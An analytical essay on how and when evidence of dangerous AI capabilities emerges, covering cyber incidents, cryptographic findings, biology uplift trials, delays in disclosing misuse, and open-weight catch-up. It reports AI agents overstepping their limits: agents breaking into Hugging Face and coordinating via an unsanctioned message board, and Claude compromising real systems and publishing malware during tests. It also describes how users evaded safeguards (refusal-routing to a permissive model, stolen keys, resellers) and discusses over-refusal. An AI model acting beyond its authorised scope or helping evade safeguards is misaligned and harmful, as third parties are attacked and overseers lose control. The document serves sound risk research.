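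The evidence for this incident is better than for the espionage campaign of 2025, because the victim, Hugging Face, has given its own account. It detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16, five days before OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible. Three outside researchers also spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated through a message board they were not supposed to have.

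The incident also bears on the question the AI Security Institute had left open in April. OpenAI (2026) concluded in July that the abilities seen in simulated networks "do apply in real-world settings". OpenAI wrote in its later technical report that agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments" (quoted in Small, 2026, *OpenAI Shocked the World When Its AI Agents Hacked Another Company*).

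"Hardened" is OpenAI's own description of the two networks, one of which was its own. Hugging Face's defenders stopped the attack, but only after the agents had got in. The agents pooled the work of many separate test runs and used an unusually large amount of computing, so an attacker with one ordinary account would have had far fewer resources. Even so, the agents successfully attacked a technology company with a working security team, and no human directed them.

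OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look through its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, its testing partner, had left the test machines connected to the internet, so the models in these cases did not have to escape. Claude had been told that the machines were not connected.

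In the most serious incident, Claude reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, Mythos 5 published malware that ran on 15 real systems before the hosting site removed it. In the third, an internal research model recognised that its target was real and stopped.

Claude used basic techniques in all three incidents, so they added little to what the attacks of 2025 had already shown about its abilities. They are more informative about testing, because the earliest dated from April and Anthropic had the evidence for months before anyone there noticed it in the July review. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had managed to contact by then had noticed either. Anthropic has not given a date for each incident, so some may have happened after the model involved was released.

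### Test or accident?

The Hugging Face incident was a test in the sense that OpenAI set out to measure how well its models could attack, and the incident showed this. It was also an accident, because nobody chose Hugging Face as a target or asked its permission, and OpenAI connected the break-in to its own models only on July 20, after Hugging Face had made it public. Anthropic describes its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, which makes them accidents too.

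An accident can still be good evidence of ability. It may even be better evidence than a planned test, because the targets are real and their defenders have had no warning. The main model involved in the Hugging Face incident was never released, so the incident counts against the claim that proof comes only after release. It does not show that proof can come before harm, because Hugging Face was as much a victim as if a criminal had directed the agents.

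A safer test would also have provided less evidence of the models' capabilities. OpenAI found that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. If the team had stopped the test then, OpenAI would have known that its models could get out of a closed environment, but not that they could break into another company.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

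On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public and said the findings do not affect the newer American standards for *post-quantum* cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers.

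Anthropic had published smaller results of this kind in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that researchers found using Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum digital signature scheme. The other works against a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

The HAWK attack is easier to check than the AES attack. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, explains that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. Anyone with the code can see whether it recovers secret keys and forges signatures. The AES attack only makes a very long calculation somewhat shorter, so nobody can run it to the end. A computer-checked proof can help, but an expert still has to confirm that it proves the right theorem.

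The public can do neither for the December findings, because the companies have not named the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They did report the weaknesses to the US government. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that three federal bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat on December 2, while the National Security Agency (NSA), in a separate notice the same day, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Both assessments could be right if the weaknesses are serious but will take time to exploit.

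The NSA employs many cryptographers and doesn't sell AI models, so its warning is better evidence than the companies' word alone. The companies have also moved their own switch to post-quantum cryptography forward by years, to the first half of 2027, and they probably wouldn't take on that expense if they doubted the result. It seems very likely that the weaknesses are real. It is less certain how much the models contributed, because the companies have not explained how they divided the work between the models and the researchers.

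### Proof without a victim

A developer can get conclusive proof of a dangerous capability before release when the model produces a result that other people can check without harming anyone. Software flaws and many attacks on cryptography are hard to find but fairly easy to check, just as it takes much longer to work out which two numbers multiply to 8,051 than to check that 83 times 97 does.

Software often meets this condition because a tester can run an exact copy of a program on an isolated machine, and a flaw in the copy is also a flaw in the original. Mathematics meets it even better because a problem is the same in a test as anywhere else. A company's network meets it less easily because it includes staff, habits and a security team that nobody can copy exactly. The table compares four of the cases on this basis.

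| Case | What others can check | Who can check it | Harm done by the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws found with Mythos Preview | Whether the flaw exists and the exploit works | Security firms and maintainers, then anyone once the details are public | None reported |
| HAWK attack | Whether the code recovers keys | Anyone with the code | None |
| Cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 | Whether the mathematics is right | Only people with access to the findings, which the companies restrict | None reported |
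| Hugging Face break-in | What the agents did on the servers | Both companies and their investigators | A real company lost data and credentials |

The condition helps predict when attackers are likely to supply proof first. Attackers were the first to prove that AI could carry out largely automated break-ins, which are hard to demonstrate on a copy of the target. It is unclear whether attackers or testers first showed that AI could find unknown flaws, because the Chinese-speaking group GTG-10007 was using other Claude models to do this at some point between December 2025 and August 2026. Testers were the first to show the much stronger ability to exploit such flaws in browsers and operating systems. The forecast that decisive proof will usually arrive after release therefore looks wrong for skills whose results can be checked in isolation, but more plausible for operations against defended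 organisations.

### What remains unproved about attackers

All these demonstrations came from developers, their partners or official testers, usually with safeguards reduced or switched off. Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what Claude did in its three incidents. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold under the ordinary ChatGPT setup. That figure concerns models that went beyond their instructions, so it does not measure how well the same setup would resist a user who wants an attack and keeps rephrasing the request.

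The closest evidence about inexperienced users comes from Anthropic's engineers. Carlini and colleagues report that some engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. This suggests large uplift, but they do not report how often such requests failed or what the engineers could have done with other tools. Engineers at an AI company also know far more about software than most people.

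The tests also don't show how many people would use the ability, or how soon. Some sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks and launched without causing a catastrophe. Epoch AI answers that the comparison partly relied on an early version of Mythos Preview, and that the version Anthropic gave its partners was much better at writing exploits. GPT-5.5's launch still shows that a powerful model can be released without immediate disaster.

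The damage also depends on how quickly people patch the flaws. Mythos Preview can also write exploits for flaws that are already public but that many users have not yet patched. A test can show that the model writes such an exploit, but not whether a hospital will install the update before an attacker tries it.

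## Biological research and the limits of waiting for misuse

Developers have learned a lot about cyber risk from real attacks because these are frequent and most do limited harm. They also tend to leave traces on the victim's machines and in the records of the company whose model the attacker used. A developer who has underestimated a model can therefore find out from small attacks and strengthen the model's safeguards before a large one.

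Observed misuse gives little warning in biology, because an attack with an engineered pathogen would be rare and the first one could be a catastrophe. Investigators might not even recognise it as an attack. Anthropic makes this point about a virus that already circulates in nature, whose deliberate release would be difficult to distinguish from a natural outbreak.

The preparation is also hard to recognise, since the same experiment can contribute to a vaccine or to a weapon. The Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. A company reading such a scientist's requests would find no sign of malice, because the scientist had none. Anthropic treats open malice as a sign that a user is probably not very sophisticated.

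Because biological attacks are so rare, their absence is almost no evidence of safety. As an invented example, say the chance of a confirmed attack in any year is 1% if a model is dangerous and 0.1% if it is not. A year without an attack then has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 / 0.999, or about 0.99. An initial 20% estimate that the model is dangerous would fall only to 19.9% after one year without an attack and to 18.6% after ten. In the earlier cyber example, a single period without a confirmed attack lowered the same estimate to 11%. Yet if the model is dangerous, the chance of a confirmed biological attack within those ten years is nearly 10%.

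### Five cases in Anthropic's records

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes five cases of biological research in addition to the Russian-speaking and Chinese-speaking hackers. Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no other private company had published evidence of this kind. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries involved.

| Who | Kind of research | Model | How much Claude helped |
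|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists with a state-sponsored grant, using a platform that hid their location | Changes to a mosquito-borne virus that could make it more dangerous | Not named | Filters blocked the grant application, but Claude later helped edit the research write-ups |
| A researcher with credible institutional ties | How bird flu adapts to mammals | Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's weakest class | Mostly clerical help with data analysis, ideas and study design over several weeks |
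| A reseller's customer, writing for a state-associated laboratory | How poxviruses evade the immune system | Opus 5 | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
| A state-supported researcher | A catalogue of venom toxins and a system for designing new ones, with medical aims | Not named | Helped develop both |
| A researcher in a national programme | Redesigning toxins by computer, mostly for stated medical purposes | Not named | Helped with several projects and co-wrote progress reports that kept the agents' identities vague |

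The safeguards had mixed results. In the bird flu case, Anthropic's filters kept the researcher from using its stronger models. In the first case, the platform's developer built a system that sent requests to a competitor's more permissive model when Claude would refuse them. Claude wrote much of the code, which the developer had presented as a fix for excessive refusals. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May, but the operator regained access within days.

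The filters did little to hinder the two toxin projects. Anthropic had designed them to keep novices from making known weapons, not to stop scientists from studying new compounds that could become medicines or poisons. It concluded that filters cannot reliably identify a user's intent in such work, and that developers should offer their models' most advanced biological capabilities only to verified users.

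Anthropic concludes that researchers linked to "state actors of concern" routinely evade its controls to use Claude for work with both peaceful and military applications. It does not claim that any of the scientists in these cases intended harm, or that the cases show Claude is contributing to an imminent biological threat. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

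This cautious reading seems right. Anthropic has shown only that people broke its access rules, not that their aims were malicious, so the cases are not clearly observed misuse. A virologist would want a capable assistant for a vaccine as much as for a weapon, so such requests are very weak evidence that a model could help build a weapon. The poxvirus case is the most informative about ability, since Opus 5 supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. But these were for a grant application, which doesn't show that the experiment would succeed, and the proposal was to make a virus weaker.

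Outsiders can check even less about the biological cases than about the espionage case. Combs, in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quotes a social media user who complained that Anthropic's claims "cannot be verified", which is largely true here. There is no victim to give a second account, and Anthropic says that naming the scientists or their laboratories could expose them to harm.

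### The decision to protect Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had to decide on biological safeguards more than a year before it published these cases. Its policy at the time grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Every model before Claude Opus 4 had run under ASL-2, which included training models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The next level, ASL-3, called for defences against sophisticated non-state attackers.

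Anthropic's policy required the higher level, ASL-3, if a model had reached a capability threshold or, as a precaution, if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. When Anthropic released Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, it judged that the model did not need ASL-3 but warned that models in the near future might.

Opus 4 performed clearly better on the key tests, and Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model needed the stronger protections. The company released it under ASL-3 in May 2025 but said it had not determined whether the model required them. Anthropic later said it was concerned that AI could help people with basic scientific or technical backgrounds who might try to develop such weapons.

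Anthropic did have some positive evidence. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that Opus 4 had been better than earlier models at advising novices on producing biological weapons, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a controlled trial with uplift ratios of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues write that Anthropic's trials on acquiring bioweapons contributed to the decision. They also criticise earlier trials of this kind for very small samples of around 8 to 10 people.

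The new protections were narrow. Filters checked requests and answers for extended help with making such weapons, but did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. It said it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

### A trial in a real laboratory

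Nine months later, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that compelling evidence of high risk was still missing despite significant effort, including a well-resourced randomised trial. He did not name the trial and called its results "forthcoming", but he probably meant one that researchers at the nonprofit Active Site had posted six days earlier. The Frontier Model Forum was one of its funders.

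Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe how 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models included Opus 4, without the filters that Anthropic had just added. Scientists judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

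The participants attempted five tasks. Three of them (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) were the core steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The success rates come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* and the trial paper.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
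| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed all three core tasks, so the trial found no significant benefit on its main measure. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, 7.8% to 6.6%. The AI group got further through almost all of the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect and even a lower chance of success with AI, but it makes a very large benefit unlikely.

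The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

The trial had limited power because the work was harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the lower rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

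Given these figures, the trial is moderate evidence against a large effect and weak evidence against a small one. If AI doubled the odds, a trial like this would still find no significant effect 64% of the time, compared with about 95% if AI had no effect. The likelihood ratio is 0.64 / 0.95, or 0.67, so someone who thought a doubling and no effect equally likely would lower their probability of a doubling from 50% to 40%. The same calculation for a tripling gives 22%. It uses only the fact that the result was not significant, and a full analysis of the data would be somewhat more informative.

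### Why other trials found more

Trials on computers have found much larger effects. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to several AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They outperformed experts on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not using them well. The participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected their effort, and a few found some of the questions online.

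The UK's AISI found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. Their likelihood of success rose by a smaller factor. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% of the AI group had, which is 2.7 times the share.

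AI therefore seems to help novices much more with written tasks than with laboratory work, where they need manual skill and must recognise when something has gone wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, draws a similar conclusion. However, AISI reports that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues looked for the same link in the cell-growing task and did not find it. The heavier users in AISI's work may have succeeded more often simply because they were more determined.

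Two smaller trials add little evidence for either side. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which employees without laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a test protein. The results tended to favour the AI group, but each group had only five people.

In November 2026, the AI company Reflection tested whether novices planning the reconstruction of a dangerous virus would get more help from its model Beam than from an existing model, Kimi K3. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives mean scores of 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. Nine of the ten people using Beam and eight of the ten using Kimi K3 scored zero, so Kimi K3's higher mean is due entirely to two people. The exercise was also done only on paper. It can provide some evidence about whether Beam adds to the existing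 danger, but not about whether either model would enable an attack.

### What the missing proof means

This record can be read as showing that Anthropic was too cautious. Researchers gave beginners unfiltered access to the model Anthropic had worried about and several others, and found no significant improvement in the beginners' ability to complete the core work. Karnofsky is "pretty uncertain" whether making the filters hard to evade was worth the effort, but he credits the policy with getting the company to build stronger defences than it otherwise would have.

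Precaution also has drawbacks for users. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that deliberately blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model. In August, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic had reduced these diversions by about 85%, but that the model was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

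The opposite view is that nobody should wait for this kind of proof, because only an attack or an experiment too dangerous to run would be fully convincing. Anthropic defended its broad filters on Fable 5 similarly, arguing that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. On this view, a failure to find proof should not count against a precaution, because the precaution was never based on proof.

The trial results fit the second reading better, because they do not rule out an effect large enough to matter. Hong and colleagues' statistical model estimates that AI multiplied success on the three core tasks by 1.32, though with wide uncertainty. At that rate, success would rise from 6.6% to about 8.7%. A trial of this size would usually miss such a change, but if 1,000 people attempted something equally hard, about 21 more would succeed. The participants were also beginners, whereas an attacker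 might be a trained biologist, who could ask better questions and recognise a wrong answer. On the other hand, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which many attackers would lack, and did not have to obtain dangerous materials or combine the tasks into one project.

Taken too far, though, the second reading could justify almost any restriction, because a developer can rarely prove that a capable model would never help anyone. Waiting for a better trial is also very different from waiting for an attack. Researchers can study most of the relevant skills with harmless substitutes, as Active Site did, and AISI has checked some AI-written protocols in a real laboratory. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. That is more than three times as many as Active Site had, but not impossible. A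 developer could apply protections before such a trial and relax them if the results were reassuring, as Anthropic's 2025 decision allowed. How long to keep them in the meantime depends on the downsides of acting early and of waiting.

Newer models make it harder to argue that precautions are excessive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, treats the model as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic judged that the model had not reached the higher threshold, for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached these conclusions through tests before release, without any known attack.

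Anthropic has described the strength of this evidence inconsistently. In August 2026 it wrote that its assessments "show" that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift. In September it wrote only that the evidence on today's models was "no longer certain" enough to offer the assurance it had given for older ones, and that it had added the stronger safeguards out of caution. The first statement is close to a claim of proof, while the second means only that Anthropic could not rule out the danger. Active Site's trial cannot settle which is right, because it ended almost ten months before Fable 5 came out.

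## How late misuse is noticed and made public

Evidence from real attacks takes time to reach the people who could act on it. Someone who calls an attack the "first evidence" that a model is dangerous may mean any of five moments:

1. **Release:** the developer makes the model available.
2. **First misuse:** someone begins to use it for an attack.
3. **Detection:** the developer, a victim or an outsider notices.
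4. **Publication:** someone describes the case in public.
5. **Outside confirmation:** someone with separate records supports the account.

The developer usually has its first evidence when it detects the misuse, but the public has none until the evidence is published. Anyone who insists on outside confirmation may wait indefinitely.

### A timeline of the published cases

The timeline below covers the two 2025 campaigns and Anthropic's next large collection of cases, which is dated September 10, 2026 and covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

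That collection covers much more than hacking and biology. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency, and more than 4,700 AI personas on dating apps to a studio in China. It also found Russian freelancers building software for a swarm of attack drones. It linked a platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf to S2T, a surveillance company that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had investigated in 2023.

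| Case | First misuse | Detection or ban | Publication | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | Not published | June 2025, or later that summer | August 2025 | None public |
| Espionage | Not published | Mid-September 2025 | November 13, 2025 | None public from a victim or investigator |
| Fake news sites | Sites registered in mid-2025 | Signs of coordination on September 11, 2025 | September 10, 2026 | None given |
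| Dating apps | By April 2026 | April 2026 | September 10, 2026 | None given |
| Hacktivist | Spring 2026 | Not published | September 10, 2026 | None given |
| Virology platform | Not published | May 2026 | September 10, 2026 | None given |
| Drone swarm | Mid-May 2026 | By August 2026 | September 10, 2026 | None given |
| S2T platform | Not published | June 2026 | September 10, 2026 | Forbidden Stories described a similar product in February 2023 |
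| Russian espionage | Not published | By August 2026 | September 10, 2026 | Microsoft described the hotel Wi-Fi method in July 2026 |

Anthropic published the espionage case about two months after detecting it. For the 2026 collection, the delay between disruption and publication ranged from about ten days for anything stopped at the end of August to just over nine months for anything stopped at the start of December. The fake news sites may have taken longest to be made public. They posted almost identical articles within three minutes of each other on September 11, 2025, and if Anthropic noticed that day, it took 364 days to tell the public.

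The delay in the extortion case depends on which of Anthropic's conflicting dates is right. In November, Anthropic gave a date of June 2025, which would mean a delay of two to three months, but its August report said "recently disrupted", which suggests weeks. Perhaps Anthropic wrote the August text well before publishing it, or the attacker carried on after Anthropic first noticed. The discrepancy of a month or two matters little for judging the attack, but it is about as long as the delay.

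The date of the first misuse is not public for either 2025 campaign, so nobody outside Anthropic can say how long the attackers worked unnoticed. Model release dates set an upper limit. If the espionage group used Opus 4.1, which came out on August 5, it had at most about six weeks before detection. With Opus 4 or Sonnet 4, it could have had almost four months. Anthropic writes that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection, so a shorter campaign might have escaped notice.

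The five moments can also come in a different order. Microsoft described the Russian group's method two months before Anthropic published its case. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to an operation that mass-produced political posts in Kenya, and researchers at All Eyes on Wagner alerted Anthropic to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. In 2025, Anthropic found some North Korean accounts through public reporting. In these cases an outsider had evidence first, though that evidence was not always about Claude.

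### How quickly open-weight models catch up

A few months' delay matters more because abilities don't stay with the company that developed them. Open-weight models soon reach similar levels, and nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag on an index of general ability. A model's lag at launch is the time between the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score and the day the open-weight model's weights became public. Several leading open-weight models were roughly two to six months behind at launch. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release on November 4, 2026. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because the gap grows every day until a better open-weight model appears.

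The lag is longer for cyber skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

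To compare this lag with the delay in publishing misuse, add up the steps:

time from release to publication = time to first misuse + time to detection + time to publication

If the total is longer than the open-weight lag, anyone can already download a comparable model by the time the public sees the proof.

In the espionage case, the total time from model release to public disclosure is 100 days if the attackers used Opus 4.1 and 175 days if they used Opus 4 or Sonnet 4. Both are under six months, so the proof probably came out before an open-weight model had caught up. If the attackers used Sonnet 3.7, from February 2025, the total is almost nine months, which is within the range AISI measured for that year.

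The balance looks worse for some of the 2026 cases. Any case that Anthropic disrupted in December 2025 was published more than eight months later. That delay alone is longer than the whole cyber lag, without counting the time between the model's release and its misuse. A halt ordered because of such a case might delay stronger models but could not take back the ability the case revealed.

Attackers also often use older models. In the bird flu case, which Anthropic discovered in May 2026, the researcher had used Sonnet 4, which was then a year old. An open-weight model with similar general ability had very probably appeared by then, although open-weight models may lag by a different amount in biology.

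### Is a comparable score a comparable danger?

Two models with similar benchmark scores may differ more in practice than the scores suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind closed ones on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones, possibly because developers tune their models to the public ones. If the longer estimate is more accurate, there is more time for evidence of misuse to become public before open models catch up.

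A developer can also deliberately weaken a dangerous skill. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes how the model's developer, Moonshot, reduced its ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights. The general index may therefore overstate how useful the model is to an attacker. It is uncertain how long the reduction will last, since anyone with the weights can train the model further.

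An open-weight model may be more useful to an attacker than a closed model with the same score. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Starting from a fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw, but this is still real attack work, and no AI company was in a position to observe or stop it.

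In June, Uren (2026) concluded in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that offensive cyber abilities could no longer be restricted to well-meaning users. This conclusion seems right for the kinds of attack in Anthropic's published cases, and the NCSC has since found attackers using cheap open models. It goes too far for the newest abilities, because defenders still have six to seven months to fix flaws before the best attack tools become downloadable.

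Evidence from tests before release gives defenders more of that time. The lag starts when a closed model is released publicly, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a developer proves a danger in testing, defenders still have the full lag, plus however long the developer holds the model back.

### What a developer cannot see

A developer relies on its own records to detect misuse, and Anthropic acknowledges that it has only "visibility into Claude usage". When an attacker uses several models, each company sees only part of the activity. The dating app studio used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for pictures and suggested replies. A Chinese researcher who built targeting software with Claude also ran a separate model on an internal network. If the attacker runs everything on an open-weight model, no developer has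 any records.

Misuse of Claude itself can also be hard to see. Some customers reach it through services with *zero data retention*, which do not store the content of requests. The virology platform used such a service to hide what its scientists were asking, and its users were still reaching Claude this way after the bans.

Resellers hide who is using a model. The poxvirus grant application came through a reseller's account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. From outside, such an account looks like one very busy user with scattered interests, and banning it does not identify any of the people behind it.

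Stolen *API keys*, the codes that let a customer's software use a model, make an attacker look like that customer. The hacktivist worked entirely on stolen keys for a month, using software that switched between them so that the attack traffic blended in with the owners' normal use. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Sometimes the user doesn't know which model is answering. Anthropic reports that Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and returned Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. One customer, probably linked to the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. An investigator with only the customer's account would record this as misuse of Kimi, even though Claude did the work according to Anthropic's records.

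Developers have some advantages over other observers. Social media companies usually notice a propaganda campaign when its posts are already circulating, whereas Anthropic may see someone planning it. Investigators of weapons programmes have traditionally worked from recovered hardware and public sources. A group in Yemen that test-fired a guided rocket went back to Claude within hours to find out why the test had apparently failed, so the evidence was in Anthropic's records almost at once. Anthropic has not said publicly when its staff noticed that evidence.

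### Why the first report need not be the first case

With this many ways to stay hidden, the earliest published attack is unlikely to be the earliest attack. Suppose each case has a 10% chance of ever becoming public, independently of the others. The average number of hidden cases before the first one that becomes public is then

(1 − 0.1) / 0.1 = 9

The 10% figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one. Anthropic claims only that the espionage campaign it reported in November was the "first reported" of its kind and, it believes, the "first documented" attack carried out largely without human intervention at scale. Three months earlier, it had listed a Chinese attacker who used Claude for nearly all of the tactics in the MITRE catalogue. The November case was a first because of how little people did, which is the part of Anthropic's account that outsiders are least able to check.

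The same problem distorts comparisons between developers. If five developers' models each have 100 cases of misuse, and one developer finds and publishes 50 while the others publish 5 each, the public sees 70 cases. The developer that looked hardest and disclosed most accounts for 71% of those cases, although it had only 20% of the misuse.

Anthropic may be in roughly this position. Martin (2026) notes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the company's September report analysed several campaigns in depth and included technical indicators, unlike similar reporting from OpenAI. The article's headline also shows a drawback of disclosure, since a company that publishes nothing avoids having its product linked to Russian spies. Security experts largely praised the report, though.

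Martin also points out that Anthropic gave no overall figures for the misuse it detects. Without those figures and comparable ones from other developers, the published cases cannot show whether Claude is misused more than its rivals or whether misuse is growing. They also do not show how safe Anthropic's newest models are. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable, but Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so that finding covers June to August at most. Some of the attacks in the table took longer than that to become public.

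### Private warnings

Publication dates overstate the delay for some of the people who most need the information. In the espionage case, Anthropic notified victims and the authorities during a ten-day investigation, so a victim could have learned of the attack weeks before the public did. In the virology case, Anthropic shared its findings with governments and the other AI companies affected, and worked with partners to take down the networks the platform used to get around Anthropic's regional blocks. In the dating-app case, it told Apple and Google how the studio had evaded their app reviews.

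Companies also have good reasons to wait before announcing misuse. An early announcement could prompt attackers to destroy evidence or move to another service while investigators are still tracing their accounts. It could also spread errors, because a company may need weeks to find out how many victims there were and who was responsible.

Detection matters much more than publication for stopping a particular attack. But a private warning reaches only the people the company knows about and chooses to tell. Other organisations cannot search their own networks for the same attacker, and researchers cannot check the company's account or compare it with test results. Legislators deciding whether models like this need stricter rules may have no evidence they can cite in public.

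Private action also doesn't always end the misuse. Within weeks of the May bans, the virology platform's operator had resumed developing it through ordinary subscriptions under new identities. The group in Yemen had already built simulation software that worked without Claude. In each case, the people involved had months to adapt before the public read about it.

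## Setting thresholds when proof may come only after release

A developer that strengthens a model's safeguards only after an attack accepts the harm from that attack, and from any others that happen before the evidence reaches people who can act on it. A developer that uses a precautionary trigger can avoid some of that harm, but will sometimes restrict a model that would have hurt nobody.

### The argument for acting before proof

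The argument for a precautionary trigger runs as follows:

1. Decisive proof of some dangers may arrive only through harm.
2. Some of these harms are too large to wait for.
3. So a developer should apply protections once it can no longer rule such a danger out.

Proof can come before release, as it did with Astra and Mythos Preview, whose software exploits testers could check safely. Testers have no comparable way to prove that a model would let a small group cause an epidemic. Developers therefore still need precautionary triggers, most of all for capabilities they cannot test decisively.

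The claim that some harms are too large to wait for proof is open to abuse, because anyone who wants a restriction can imagine a disaster big enough to justify it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) partly addressed this by requiring the company to map the most likely and serious threats, specifying for each the actor, the route of attack, a skill the model might still lack and the type of harm. A science graduate who gets help spreading a known pathogen is a specific threat of this kind, and waiting for the first case would be reckless. A criminal who extorts companies is just as specific a threat, but the harm is far smaller, so developers can learn from early cases.

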